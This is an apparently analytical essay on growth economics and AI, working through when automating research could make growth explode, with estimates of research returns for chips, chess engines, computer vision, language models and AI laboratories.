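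The effect of automating only research is less certain. Trammell and Korinek assume that people remain the scarce input in production, which makes the condition stricter than in the table above. λ must exceed β, so r must be above one. With r at about a third, automating research raises long-run technology growth only from a third to a half of the population growth rate.

Growth could still be very fast for a while. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of these chips had been doubling about every ten months. The United States spends less than 2% of its GDP on information processing equipment, so research could expand a lot before a shortage of workers to make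 chips slowed it down. During that time, the new researchers might work out how to automate production, so a temporary boom in research could change growth permanently.

The value of r could also be higher for machines than for people. Human researchers are separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas a laboratory with more computing power could run a larger AI system instead of just more systems. The average ability of human researchers may also fall as more people go into research, but a laboratory can keep copying its best AI system. Trammell and Korinek report an estimate that r would be about 0.6 without this decline in ability. At r = 0.6 and a labour share of 0.6, fully automating research would put the economy almost exactly at the one-sector threshold, even if production were automated no further (own arithmetic). Returns also seem higher in chips and software than in the economy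 as a whole, a difference that a model with a single research sector cannot represent.

However, some discoveries depend on information that comes only from making and using things. People have this information, but millions of virtual researchers might run short of it. This is less of a problem for the one-sector condition if such information accumulates in proportion to output, because it then grows at the same rate that the condition already assumes for machines.

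### Is a shortage of researchers what limits growth?

All these calculations assume that the economy needs more research input and that output can buy it. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, the semi-endogenous view is that rich countries are already growing about as fast as they can and are mainly short of research talent. Machines that provide this talent would then raise growth a lot. Other growth theories lead to a different conclusion.

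In some models, adding parallel research has almost no effect beyond a certain point, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence, so growth approaches a maximum rate however many researchers there are. Automating research would bring growth to that rate sooner but could not push it higher unless better technology also raised the maximum. The history of growth does not rule out such a limit. Research effort has increased and growth has not, which could mean that ideas are getting harder to find or that extra researchers add very little. Trammell and Korinek point out that the estimate by Bloom and colleagues gives the ratio λ/β but does not determine whether both numbers are high or both are low.

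Falling profits may also limit growth. A company earns money from an innovation only until a better one replaces it. If innovations arrive faster and faster, each earns money for less time, until companies no longer have a reason to invest. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which every innovation needs a step that machines can do and a step that needs human researchers. Speeding up the machine step shortens the time each innovation earns money, so companies spend less on the human step, and growth can fall. In some older models of this kind, capital is already the only input to research, and growth still does not explode.

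The argument about profit is weaker than the one about parallel research, because governments could pay for research that companies found unprofitable, as they already do for much of basic science. If parallel research has almost no effect, however, more money would not help.

### Would people save enough?

The feedback also needs people to keep turning part of their output into machines. If they consumed all the extra income, better technology would not lead to more machines or more research. The saving rate does not appear in the explosion condition, so a country that always saves 10% has the same threshold as one that always saves 30%, although it reaches it more slowly. Saving behaviour undermines the feedback only if the saving rate keeps falling towards zero as growth speeds up.

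Automation could raise or lower saving. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital income, so automation could raise saving by shifting income to the owners of machines. But saving could fall if impatient retirees own most of the machines.

Their main reply is that saving becomes too profitable to give up. In standard theory, people choose how fast their consumption grows by comparing the return on saving with their impatience:

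growth of consumption = (return on saving − impatience) / dislike of uneven consumption

Suppose impatience is 2% a year and the dislike of uneven consumption is 2. If saving earns 6%, people want their consumption to grow 2% a year. If automation raises the return to 30%, they want 14% growth, and at 100% they want 49% (own arithmetic). Consumption can grow that fast only if people invest enough to produce it. When production is fully automated and technology keeps improving, the return rises without limit, so people never want to stop the acceleration by consuming everything.

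This argument fails only if people care less and less about having more in future as they get richer. In the example, people earning a 100% return would choose 2% growth only if their dislike of uneven consumption rose from 2 to 49, and it would have to keep rising as returns rose. This seems unlikely, so I give the saving objection little weight. But the argument assumes that the machines' owners can keep the returns. A high tax on capital could stop the acceleration even if everyone wanted to save.

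### How easily do tasks replace each other?

The 46% and 64% thresholds depend on the assumption that θ equals one, which is much harder to defend. Aghion and colleagues find that if θ is below one, partial automation is not enough for growth to explode, although growth may still speed up for a long time before the remaining human tasks limit it.

History gives some reason to doubt that θ is one. If it were, two centuries of automation should have raised both the growth rate and capital's share of income, but Aghion and colleagues point out that both were fairly stable in the twentieth century. This evidence is not conclusive, because people may have invented new tasks as fast as machines took over old ones. Even if growth has a limit, the limit could be high. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) objects that people who predict bottlenecks from inputs that cannot accumulate rarely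 calculate how much faster growth could become before those bottlenecks take effect.

Korinek and Suh also identify a way for growth to take off with θ below one. Imagine an economy with a hundred workers and a hundred machines, each of which can do one person's work. If machines suddenly become able to do 80% of tasks, there are too few to do all that work, so people continue to do some of it. Each additional machine then frees a person for a task that only people can do, so an additional machine is as valuable as an additional worker. Saving alone can then make output grow quickly, without the usual diminishing returns.

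This lasts only while machines are scarce. In the example, the remaining 20% of tasks occupies all 100 workers once the economy has 400 machines (own arithmetic). After that, human labour is scarce again and growth slows, unless machines can do more of the tasks by then. If machines can eventually do every task, human labour never becomes scarce again.

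## Is there a critical mass of AI research or AI capital?

The explosion conditions derived so far depend on parameters, such as how fast ideas get harder to find and what share of the work machines can do, not on how many machines or AI researchers an economy starts with. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p with p above one, starting with less technology delays the explosion but does not prevent it. The earlier p = 2 economy took 50 years to reach infinity, and would take 500 if it started with a tenth of the technology (own arithmetic).

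A critical mass is a threshold in the level of a stock. A lump of uranium, for example, sustains a chain reaction only if it is large enough, because too many neutrons escape from a small one. An economy has a critical mass if, with the same parameters, growth dies out when it starts with few machines and takes off when it starts with many. A single large investment could then change the growth regime permanently. If the parameters alone determine whether growth takes off, the same investment would just bring the outcome forward.

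### A stock of machines that has to be large enough

The simplest economy with a critical mass follows the equation

dK/dt = s K^a − d K

K is the stock of machines, K^a is output, s is the fraction of output that people save and d is the fraction of machines that wear out each year. Solow's model has the same form with a below one, and from any starting level its stock settles where saving just replaces the machines that wear out. If a is above one, output per machine rises with the stock. There is still one level at which saving just replaces worn-out machines, but the stock keeps growing if it starts slightly above that level and shrinks if it starts slightly below.

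With s = d = 0.1, the dividing stock is K = 1. The table shows what happens at a = 1.2 if the economy starts 10% below, at, or 10% above that stock (own calculations).

| Year | Start at 0.9 | Start at 1 | Start at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 150 | 0.17 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 1 | infinite (from year 198) |

The two economies are hard to tell apart at first, because one shrinks 0.21% a year and the other grows 0.19%. Two centuries later, the shrinking economy has almost no machines, and the growing one is outside the range in which the equation makes sense.

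The dividing stock is (d/s)^(1/(a−1)), so even in this economy, how many machines are enough depends heavily on the saving rate. If people saved 20% of output instead of 10%, the dividing stock would fall from 1 to about 0.03.

It is also hard to get *a* above one. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the exponent on machines is the automation share, which can't exceed one. For *a* to exceed one, something besides automation has to make each machine more productive as the stock grows, such as people learning to build better machines by building more of them.

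### What happens when technology improves too

The critical mass shrinks or disappears if technology also improves for other reasons. Better technology raises the output of every machine, so a smaller stock can produce enough to replace itself. At a = 1.2, each 1% improvement lowers the threshold at which saving equals wear by about 5%. If technology improves 2% a year, the threshold falls about 10% a year, the same rate at which the stock of machines would shrink if none were replaced. Because some are replaced, even a tiny stock shrinks more slowly than the threshold and eventually exceeds it.

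In general, the critical mass disappears if technology improves by at least (a−1)d a year. Slower progress lowers it but does not remove it. If technology improves 1% a year indefinitely, the starting stock that separates decline from takeoff is about 0.03 instead of 1 (own arithmetic).

In the models of automated research, the machines produce the improvement. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, presents ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's proof of the explosion condition, which does not depend on how fast machines wear out. The proof rescales machines and ideas so that, apart from wear, the growth of each depends only on the other. It then checks whether the product of the two effects exceeds one.

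The main steps of the proof leave out wear, and a remark then explains why wear can't prevent the explosion. Wear removes a fixed proportion of machines, while the feedback rises more than proportionally, so the feedback outweighs wear once technology is advanced enough. In the table, the machines disappear before that happens. They can't do so in the proof, because it assumes that a is below one for any given level of technology, which means a small stock produces a lot per machine and rebuilds itself. Technology keeps rising in the meantime because ideas don't wear out.

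Wear still affects the date. Suppose capital's share is one half in both production and research, and β is one half. If machines keep pace with output, doubling the rate of wear halves the research input at each level of technology and so doubles the time to infinity (own arithmetic).

A critical mass of capital therefore exists only if machines alone have rising returns and progress from other sources is slow. This combination seems unlikely for AI, since people would keep doing research even if the first AI systems contributed little.

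### When expectations decide

The case for a critical mass is stronger when an investment pays only if it is large, or only if other people invest too. In a 1990 growth model by Costas Azariadis and Allan Drazen, for example, the returns to education rise sharply once the average level of skill passes a critical range, because skilled people make one another more productive. Two countries with the same technology can then grow at different rates indefinitely if one starts above that range and the other below it.

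Suzusho (2026), in *AI Investment and Economic Growth*, applies similar reasoning to companies that might adopt AI. In the model, AI has no effect on a company's technology until the company has spent a minimum share of its output on things like data systems, legal compliance and reorganisation. Workers decide how much time to spend on learning before they know whether companies will invest. Workers' education and companies' adoption of AI each make the other more valuable.

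The following illustration, worked out from Suzusho's equations, shows how this can produce two outcomes. Suppose companies can invest 30% of their output. The first 10% of output pays only for the preparation, and the rest of the investment improves their technology by 14% in the next period. Money is measured so that a full-time worker initially produces 100.

| | Workers expect no AI | Workers expect AI |
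|---|---|---|
| Time spent on education | 25% | 32% |
| Cost of investing in AI | 22.5 | 20.3 |
| Return on the investment | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| Do companies invest? | no | yes |

Either expectation comes true. If no preparation were needed, the return in the pessimistic column would be 31.5, companies would invest regardless of what workers expected, and only the good outcome would be possible.

The initial stock does not determine which outcome occurs, unlike in the economy with too few machines. A credible promise to invest could be enough to move the economy from one outcome to the other. In Suzusho's model, the good outcome is steady growth and the bad one is no growth, so neither is an explosion.

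The evidence for such a trap is thin. Suzusho says that the United States and China grow despite high adoption costs, while Japan grows slowly despite low costs. He attributes the difference to skills and to how well companies use AI. The model could fit almost any growth record if its parameters can be chosen afterwards in this way. Suzusho also acknowledges that the minimum investment is hard to measure.

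The trap probably matters less for the companies that develop AI than for companies that might use it. Cunningham and colleagues regard it as self-evident that better AI already brings developers more revenue, which pays for more chips. But slow adoption elsewhere could still delay a growth takeoff, because the one-sector explosion condition depends heavily on the share of ordinary production that machines can do.

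### Technologies that lie dormant

An economy can also cross a threshold without a push. In a 2002 model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, people know two ways of producing the same good. The old one needs land, which is in fixed supply, while the new one needs only labour and capital. At first everyone uses the old method because the new one is too unproductive. Population growth absorbs the gains from better technology, so income per person stays flat.

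Meanwhile, the new method keeps improving even though nobody uses it. Once it becomes profitable, labour and capital move into it, land no longer limits production, and income per person starts to rise. This requires neither a critical mass of factories nor a change in expectations. The takeoff will happen if the new method improves fast enough, but output shows no sign of it beforehand.

Automated research could follow a similar pattern. Suppose an AI system can do a research task at 100 times the cost of a person, and its cost halves every year. For more than six and a half years, laboratories have no reason to use it, so rapid progress in AI has no effect on research. In the seventh year, it becomes cheaper than the person (own arithmetic).

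Hansen and Prescott take the improvement of both methods as given. In 2000, Oded Galor and David Weil explained that improvement within their model, using the feedback between population and ideas that Kremer studied. For a long time this feedback barely raises living standards, but eventually technology changes fast enough that parents find it worthwhile to educate their children. Education speeds up technological progress further, and families later choose to have fewer children, which lets income per person rise.

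The poor, stable economy disappears only once the population is large enough, which looks like a critical mass of people. However, the poor economy itself makes the population grow until it reaches that size. Both models explain how a long period of stagnation can end suddenly, but growth settles at a steady rate after the takeoff, so they give no reason to expect it to keep accelerating.

### How much of the research does AI have to supply?

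Similar reasoning applies to AI's share of research. Suppose a laboratory has L human researchers and N chips, and that each chip does the work of A people, where A is the efficiency of its AI software. If people and AI are perfect substitutes, total research effort is

R = L + A N

Let m be the fraction of this effort that AI supplies. With the number of people and chips fixed, a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by m%. In the idea production function, this raises the growth rate of technology by λm%, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it by β%. Progress therefore accelerates only if λm is larger than β, or

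m > β/λ = 1/r

This is a special case of a more general condition in Cunningham and colleagues. In their condition, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above one: the returns to research, the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capabilities, and the elasticity of capabilities with respect to software efficiency. Here the second number is m and the third is one.

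The table gives the share of research that AI must supply for different values of r. In the last column, each 1% improvement in software also leads the laboratory to buy 0.5% more chips, for example because better AI raises its revenue (own calculations).

| Returns to research, r | Chips fixed | Software gains pay for more chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | impossible | 83% |
| 1.2 | 83% | 56% |
| 1.8 | 56% | 37% |
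| 5 | 20% | 13% |

If chips were fixed and r were about 0.32, the estimate for the whole economy, AI would have to supply more than 300% of the research.

If r is above one, AI's share of research, m, eventually passes 1/r from any positive starting share. This threshold can easily be mistaken for a critical mass that AI needs at the start. Software keeps improving even below the threshold, because people and AI continue to do research. Each improvement raises AI's contribution while the number of people stays the same, so m rises towards 100%. If AI supplies 10% of research and the threshold is 56%, the process therefore continues without anybody adding a lot more AI, and the threshold only affects when the crossing happens.

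Progress slows down before that date, so a slowdown in AI progress does not rule out a later explosion. Suppose r is 1.8, λ is 1, AI initially supplies 10% of research, and software efficiency initially triples every year, one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. The growth rate falls by almost half over the first three and a half years. By then, software is 11 times as efficient as at the start and AI supplies 56% of research. Growth then picks up, regains its initial rate after seven years, and reaches infinity after about nine. If AI initially supplies only 1% of research, growth takes 36 years to reach infinity, and its rate falls by about 85% before it recovers (own arithmetic).

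This result depends on AI being able to replace people in every part of research. If some tasks still need people, AI's contribution may stop rising before it reaches 1/r.

A growing supply of chips also makes progress accelerate sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a laboratory's chips grew that fast while software efficiency tripled every year and r was 1.8, progress would accelerate once AI supplied 27% of research, compared with 56% without chip growth (own arithmetic). But if the extra chips came from outside the loop, the acceleration would not be self-sustaining. If the supply stopped growing while AI's share was still below 56%, progress would slow down again.

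The last column of the table differs because software improvements pay for the chips. The chip purchases are therefore part of the feedback, so they lower the threshold itself for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can happen inside a single AI company long before AI has a visible effect on GDP.

### Laboratories that learn from one another

The share threshold treats AI research as one laboratory, but several organisations develop AI and learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models such a group with a "reproduction number", a term from epidemiology for the average number of people each infected person infects. For AI, it compares how much an improvement speeds up later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the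 next if the number is above one and fade if it is below one.

When people and AI are perfect substitutes and chips are fixed, the reproduction number equals r times AI's share of research. Burtsev also allows for gains that never reach the next AI system, for example because nobody has time to test them. If r is 1.8 and AI supplies 80% of research, the reproduction number is 1.44. If only half the gains reach the next system, it falls to 0.72 and progress does not accelerate (own arithmetic).

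Adding money or researchers does not change the reproduction number in Burtsev's basic model, because it speeds up both the feedback and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast an improvement's effects can grow, as in Ord's argument about loop times. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a six-month cycle, that limit is 21% a year, however large the research effort (own arithmetic).

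Now suppose that two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7. On its own, an improvement worth 1 in the first laboratory would lead to a further improvement of 0.7, then 0.49, and so on towards zero. If each laboratory also gains 0.4 from every improvement in the other, the effects last longer:

| Cycle | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
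| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |

The total grows 10% per cycle, although neither laboratory could sustain growth alone (own arithmetic). Burtsev proves the general result for any number of organisations when improvements spread without delay. The group's reproduction number is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix showing how much each organisation gains from itself and from every other. In this example it is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1.

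Sharing has to go both ways. If the second laboratory learned from the first but kept its improvements secret, the group's number would still be 0.7, because the first laboratory would gain nothing in return. Many weak links can be enough, though. If ten laboratories each have a number of 0.5 on their own and gain 0.06 from each of the other nine, the group's number is 1.04 (own arithmetic).

This is again a threshold in parameters. Adding an organisation can push a group over it, much like reaching a critical mass, but only because the new member adds links between laboratories, so ten laboratories that share nothing are no closer to the threshold than one.

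Burtsev also simulates how sharing might affect the pace of AI progress. A group of open organisations takes 2.8 years to get from the capability level he sets for human-level AI to the one he sets for superintelligence. A group of closed laboratories takes 6.1 years, even though the open group has 20% less research effort. Burtsev chose the strength of the links himself and says the values are only illustrative, so the simulation is not evidence that open research would be faster in practice.

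In these simulations, the reproduction number also changes as AI improves. It rises at first because more of the gains carry over to the next system, and falls later because the remaining ideas are harder to find. In one case with a single developer, it starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and drops below one again well before human-level AI (own arithmetic from Burtsev's formula). Superintelligence still arrives after 25 years, compared with 96 without feedback. Crossing the threshold can't explain most of that difference, because a peak just below one would have given almost the same date.

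## How quickly do new ideas get harder to find?

Economists can't observe β or r directly, so they infer them by comparing the growth of a technology with the growth of the research behind it. This gives an r of about 0.3 for the whole American economy and about 5 for computer chips. Most estimates for AI software lie between 0.8 and 2, a range that includes 1, the threshold for fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips.

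### Research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the percentage growth that one researcher produces in a year. If 100 researchers improve a product by 5% a year, and it later takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. In Romer's 1990 model, research productivity is constant. In the idea production function with λ = 1, it equals δ/A^β, so it falls by about β% for each 1% improvement in technology. β is therefore the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology improves.

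The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The American Economic Association puts this growth at a constant 35% a year. The number of researchers needed to achieve it rose more than 18-fold from the early 1970s, so research productivity fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

In a little over forty years, transistor density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers needed for one doubling itself doubled about 4.2 times. Dividing 4.2 by 21 gives β = 0.2, which implies r = 5 if λ = 1. Each doubling of density took about 15% more researchers than the one before (own arithmetic).

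Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.1 for the whole economy, the value used in the earlier examples. From 1948 to 2014, American research input rose nearly thirtyfold while productivity rose about two and a half times. For a given amount of progress, ideas became harder to find by much less in chips than in the rest of the economy, even though Moore's law is a famous example of ideas getting harder to find.

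Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder", because recent researchers achieved far more than those of the early 1970s. Moving from 32 million to 64 million times the 1970 density adds 32 million times as many transistors as the first doubling did. The objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't change β, because the growth models depend on how much research a given percentage improvement takes.

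### Estimates for software

Software becomes more efficient when it needs less computing power for the same result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly defines progress in AI software as a reduction in the computing power needed for training. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computing power, software efficiency (A) has doubled.

The most detailed data come from chess. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, followed the free chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They converted its playing strength into efficiency using the strength it gains on a faster computer. By their formula, a gain of 99 Elo points counts as a doubling of efficiency (own arithmetic). They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on the network where developers try out changes. They estimate that λ is 0.39, β is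 0.48 and r is 0.83. The standard error of r is 0.15, so the true value could be above one.

A common shortcut for estimating r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research input, which works well on a balanced growth path. Stockfish was not on such a path. Its efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23% a year, so the shortcut would give an r of about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. At the fitted values, efficiency would eventually grow only about 19% a year with the same growth in testing (own arithmetic).

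For each of the other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022, while the number of authors publishing in the field doubled about every 13 months (own calculation from their figures). In such fields, r comes out near one because efficiency and research both grew very fast. In the American economy, by contrast, research input grew almost four times as fast as productivity.

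One growth rate cannot determine several parameters, so Erdil and colleagues started with a very wide range of possible values and narrowed it using the data. For computer vision, their median estimate of r is 1.44, with a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42. Their starting range for r was centred on one, which affects the estimates more where the data are weak. For linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under given limits, the shortcut gives an r of 1.51 and their method gives 1.08. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, summarises all this work as an r of about 1.25.

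*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives two kinds of estimate. The first uses the number of published papers as research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists the central values as 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

Ho and Whitfill also used data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models tripled each year. Computing power makes up roughly two thirds of research costs, so total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year and r is about 0.96 (our calculation from their growth rates). A range of 1.2 to 1.8 for software therefore fits their paper counts much better than their OpenAI data.

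Tadepalli's own estimate of r, from October 2026, is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. It is based on efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year and laboratory staff growing almost 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure combines four estimates and focuses mainly on the computing power needed to run a finished model, because that determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years. With Tadepalli's figure for staff, r would then be 1.09 (own arithmetic).

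Other measures of efficiency differ enormously, which makes this agreement less reassuring. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) use the prices of open models to estimate a threefold improvement each year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* proposes a 60-fold improvement. With the same growth in staff, the first estimate would give an r of 1.3 and the second 4.8 (own arithmetic).

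A critic replied that the high figure depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Later models that match them therefore look remarkably efficient. The reply is convincing if the aim is to measure progress in the most efficient methods, as estimating r requires.

### Which research counts?

Research input is at least as hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but could not work out which research to count, because generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall. For the whole economy, they measured research input by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. But college graduates in 1949 were very different from those in 2015, and much of that spending may have little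 to do with productivity.

AI raises the same difficulty. Ho and Whitfill note that many language models use "residual connections", an idea inspired largely by work on computer vision. A count of only language papers would leave out that work, and a count of only OpenAI's staff would leave out all academic research. A new field starts small, so the number of its specialists grows much faster than the number of people whose ideas it uses. If the research that mattered to computer vision grew 30% a year instead of nearly 90%, the shortcut would give an r of 3.5 instead of 1.45 (own arithmetic). Estimates of r based on a narrow group are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

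Productivity is also an estimate. Erdil and colleagues compare two calculations for China that differ mainly in their figures for GDP. In one, productivity grew 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, and in the other it showed almost no growth. American figures are less controversial, but any error in productivity growth carries over directly to r.

Models that treat software, chips and the rest of the economy separately count some gains twice if they use the whole-economy r of 0.32 for the rest. American productivity growth already includes gains from better chips and software, and the research count includes the people who produced them. If computing contributed 0.3 percentage points of the 1.41% annual productivity growth, and other research grew as fast as the total, the shortcut would give an r of 0.22 for the rest of the economy instead of 0.27 (own arithmetic). Research outside computing probably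 grew more slowly, however, which would raise the estimate.

### Progress that came from computing power

Laboratories have hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two produced the progress. More chips allow more experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computing power leads to better algorithms and software progress cannot accelerate by itself.

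Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power accounts for two thirds of the effect of research input, increasing only the number of researchers has a third of the usual return. The estimate for computer vision falls from 1.26 to 0.42, the one for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and the one from OpenAI's data from 0.96 to 0.32 (own arithmetic). This correction assumes that researchers and chips combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, and that laboratories' spending reflects how much each contributes. Neither assumption is secure, but any forecast in which the number of AI researchers grows and the stock of chips does not needs some correction.

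More computing power can also make old ideas more valuable, because some improvements save a larger fraction of the computing power needed for large models than for small ones. Suppose a new training method halves the computing power needed to train a small model but cuts it tenfold for a large one. As laboratories move from small models to large ones, measured efficiency rises from two to ten times its original level without another discovery. If we compare efficiency only with staff numbers, we attribute the whole improvement to researchers, although some of the gains would stop if models stopped getting larger.

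Historical data are unlikely to separate these effects. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how many improvements they find. They concede that testing whether an improvement works in the largest models would cost as much as training such a model, which few organisations can afford.

### Two parameters and one trend

If research input and technology both grow steadily, any combination of λ and β with the right ratio fits equally well. The American data are close to this case, with a correlation of 0.974 between productivity and research input. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data contain only about as much information on the separate parameters as three independent years would. Their best estimates are 1.3 for λ and 5.4 for β, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. As long as λ is positive, the ratio λ/β is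 much more certain, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06.

But λ might not be positive. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that measured research had no effect on American productivity. Both series rose smoothly, so they provide very little evidence either way, and the belief that more researchers produce more growth must rest on other evidence. In the chess data, where testing and efficiency moved more independently, the effect of testing on efficiency is statistically significant.

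Older studies add to the doubt. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates of λ from 0.10 to 0.85 and of 1−β from 0.02 to 1.44. The second range puts β between about −0.4 and 1, far below 3.1. But many of these studies measure ideas by counting patents, and patent numbers also change when the law changes.

The long-run threshold depends only on r, but uncertainty about λ makes the immediate effect of automation uncertain. If AI increases research input tenfold overnight, progress becomes ten times as fast with λ = 1 but twice as fast with λ = 0.3 (own arithmetic).

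The assumption of balanced growth also affects estimates from AI laboratories, where staff numbers began to rise much faster after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Progress takes time to respond, so dividing growth rates soon after such a change underestimates r. For example, suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so r is one, and research growth jumps from 50% to 136% a year. Three years later, dividing the average growth rates since the jump would give an estimate of 0.62 (own arithmetic). The estimate is too high if a field is new and easy discoveries have temporarily raised its growth, as with Stockfish.

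### Do the estimates apply to AI researchers?

Nearly all these estimates describe human researchers, whose average ability may have fallen as their number grew. Ekerdt and Wu argue that dividing research spending by wages does not fully correct for this, so the effective research force may have grown more slowly than Bloom and colleagues assumed. Trammell and Korinek report an r of 0.6 without this decline, which implies that quality-adjusted research grew only about half as fast as the usual count (own arithmetic). This value is the better starting point for AI researchers, since laboratories can copy them without lowering their average ability.

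New AI systems are also better than old ones, but the standard equation treats a better researcher as equal to some number of worse ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly doubt that unlimited copies of GPT-2 would achieve much. If ability matters more than numbers, r could be higher for AI than historical data suggest. But ability may improve more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r if ability is the output that matters.

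A more serious problem is that the estimates of r come from gradual growth in research input. American research input grew about 5% a year, and even the growth in laboratory staff is small compared with a sudden thousandfold increase in AI researchers. The standard equation puts no limit on parallel research, so it implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. The estimates could therefore be accurate in the long run but greatly exaggerate progress in the first few months.

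Unlike the other estimates, the one for chess measures research input by automated tests rather than human researchers. People still chose most of what to test, so the research was not fully automated, but this measure may be closer to automated research than a count of authors is. The chess estimate of r, 0.83, is also the lowest for any single field of software.

The evidence is fairly good that r is higher for chips and software than for the whole economy, but it is not good enough to show that r for AI software exceeds 1. Most of the ranges include 1, and the few that exclude it rely on crude measures of research. Allowing for computing power could bring even their central estimates close to 1 or below it. The bracketed ranges in the table are 95% for chess and Tadepalli's estimate, and 90% for the others.

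| Sector | Data | Period | r | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | Productivity and research spending divided by wages (Bloom and colleagues, Erdil and colleagues) | 1948–2014 | 0.25–0.32 | Effect of research on productivity is not statistically clear |
| Computer chips | Transistor density and researchers (Bloom and colleagues) | early 1970s–2010s | about 5 | Assumes λ = 1 and that the right researchers were counted |
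| Chess | Stockfish's strength and number of tests (Erdil and colleagues) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | Developers may have tested more when progress looked promising |
| Computer vision | Efficiency and authors (Erdil and colleagues) | 2012–2022 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | Only one average growth rate |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Efficiency and authors (Erdil and colleagues) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | Only four years of data |
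| Linear programming | Efficiency and authors (Erdil and colleagues) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | Starting assumptions affect the result |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | Efficiency and authors (Erdil and colleagues) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | Progress inferred from a rough comparison with hardware |
| Language models | Efficiency and papers (Ho and Whitfill) | 2010s–early 2020s | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | Leaves out ideas from other fields |
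| OpenAI | Efficiency, staff and computing power (Ho and Whitfill) | 2022–2025 | about 0.96 | Leaves out research done elsewhere |
| AI laboratories | Pooled efficiency estimates and staff (Tadepalli) | mainly since 2022 | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | Efficiency estimates disagree widely |

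## How much automation is enough when software, chips and the wider economy feed each other?

The one-sector explosion condition uses a single r, but estimates of r range from about 0.3 for the whole economy to about 5 for chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026, NBER Working Paper 35155) gives each technology its own r and lets progress in one speed up research in the others. With the paper's central estimates, growth explodes once AI does 13% of the work in every sector. If AI's chips and software never improved, the same condition would require about 65% (own arithmetic), close to the 64% in the one-sector example.

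### Two technologies that help each other

Start with two technologies and a fixed number of researchers in each. Better chips let programmers test more software, and better software helps engineers design chips. Let S be the quality of software and H the quality of chips. Their growth rates are

g_S = δ_S H^u / S^(β_S)

g_H = δ_H S^v / H^(β_H)

The exponents u and v measure the spillovers between chips and software. Software progress speeds up by u% when chips get 1% better, and chip progress speeds up by v% when software gets 1% better. As before, each β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

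Suppose software improves by 1%. Chip progress speeds up by v%, and it stays faster until chips are v/β_H per cent better than they would have been, because by then the next improvement is v% harder to find. The better chips speed up software progress by u × v/β_H per cent. But software is already 1% better, so finding the next software improvement is β_S per cent harder. Growth accelerates if the help from chips is larger than this drag:

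u v / β_H > β_S, or u v > β_S β_H

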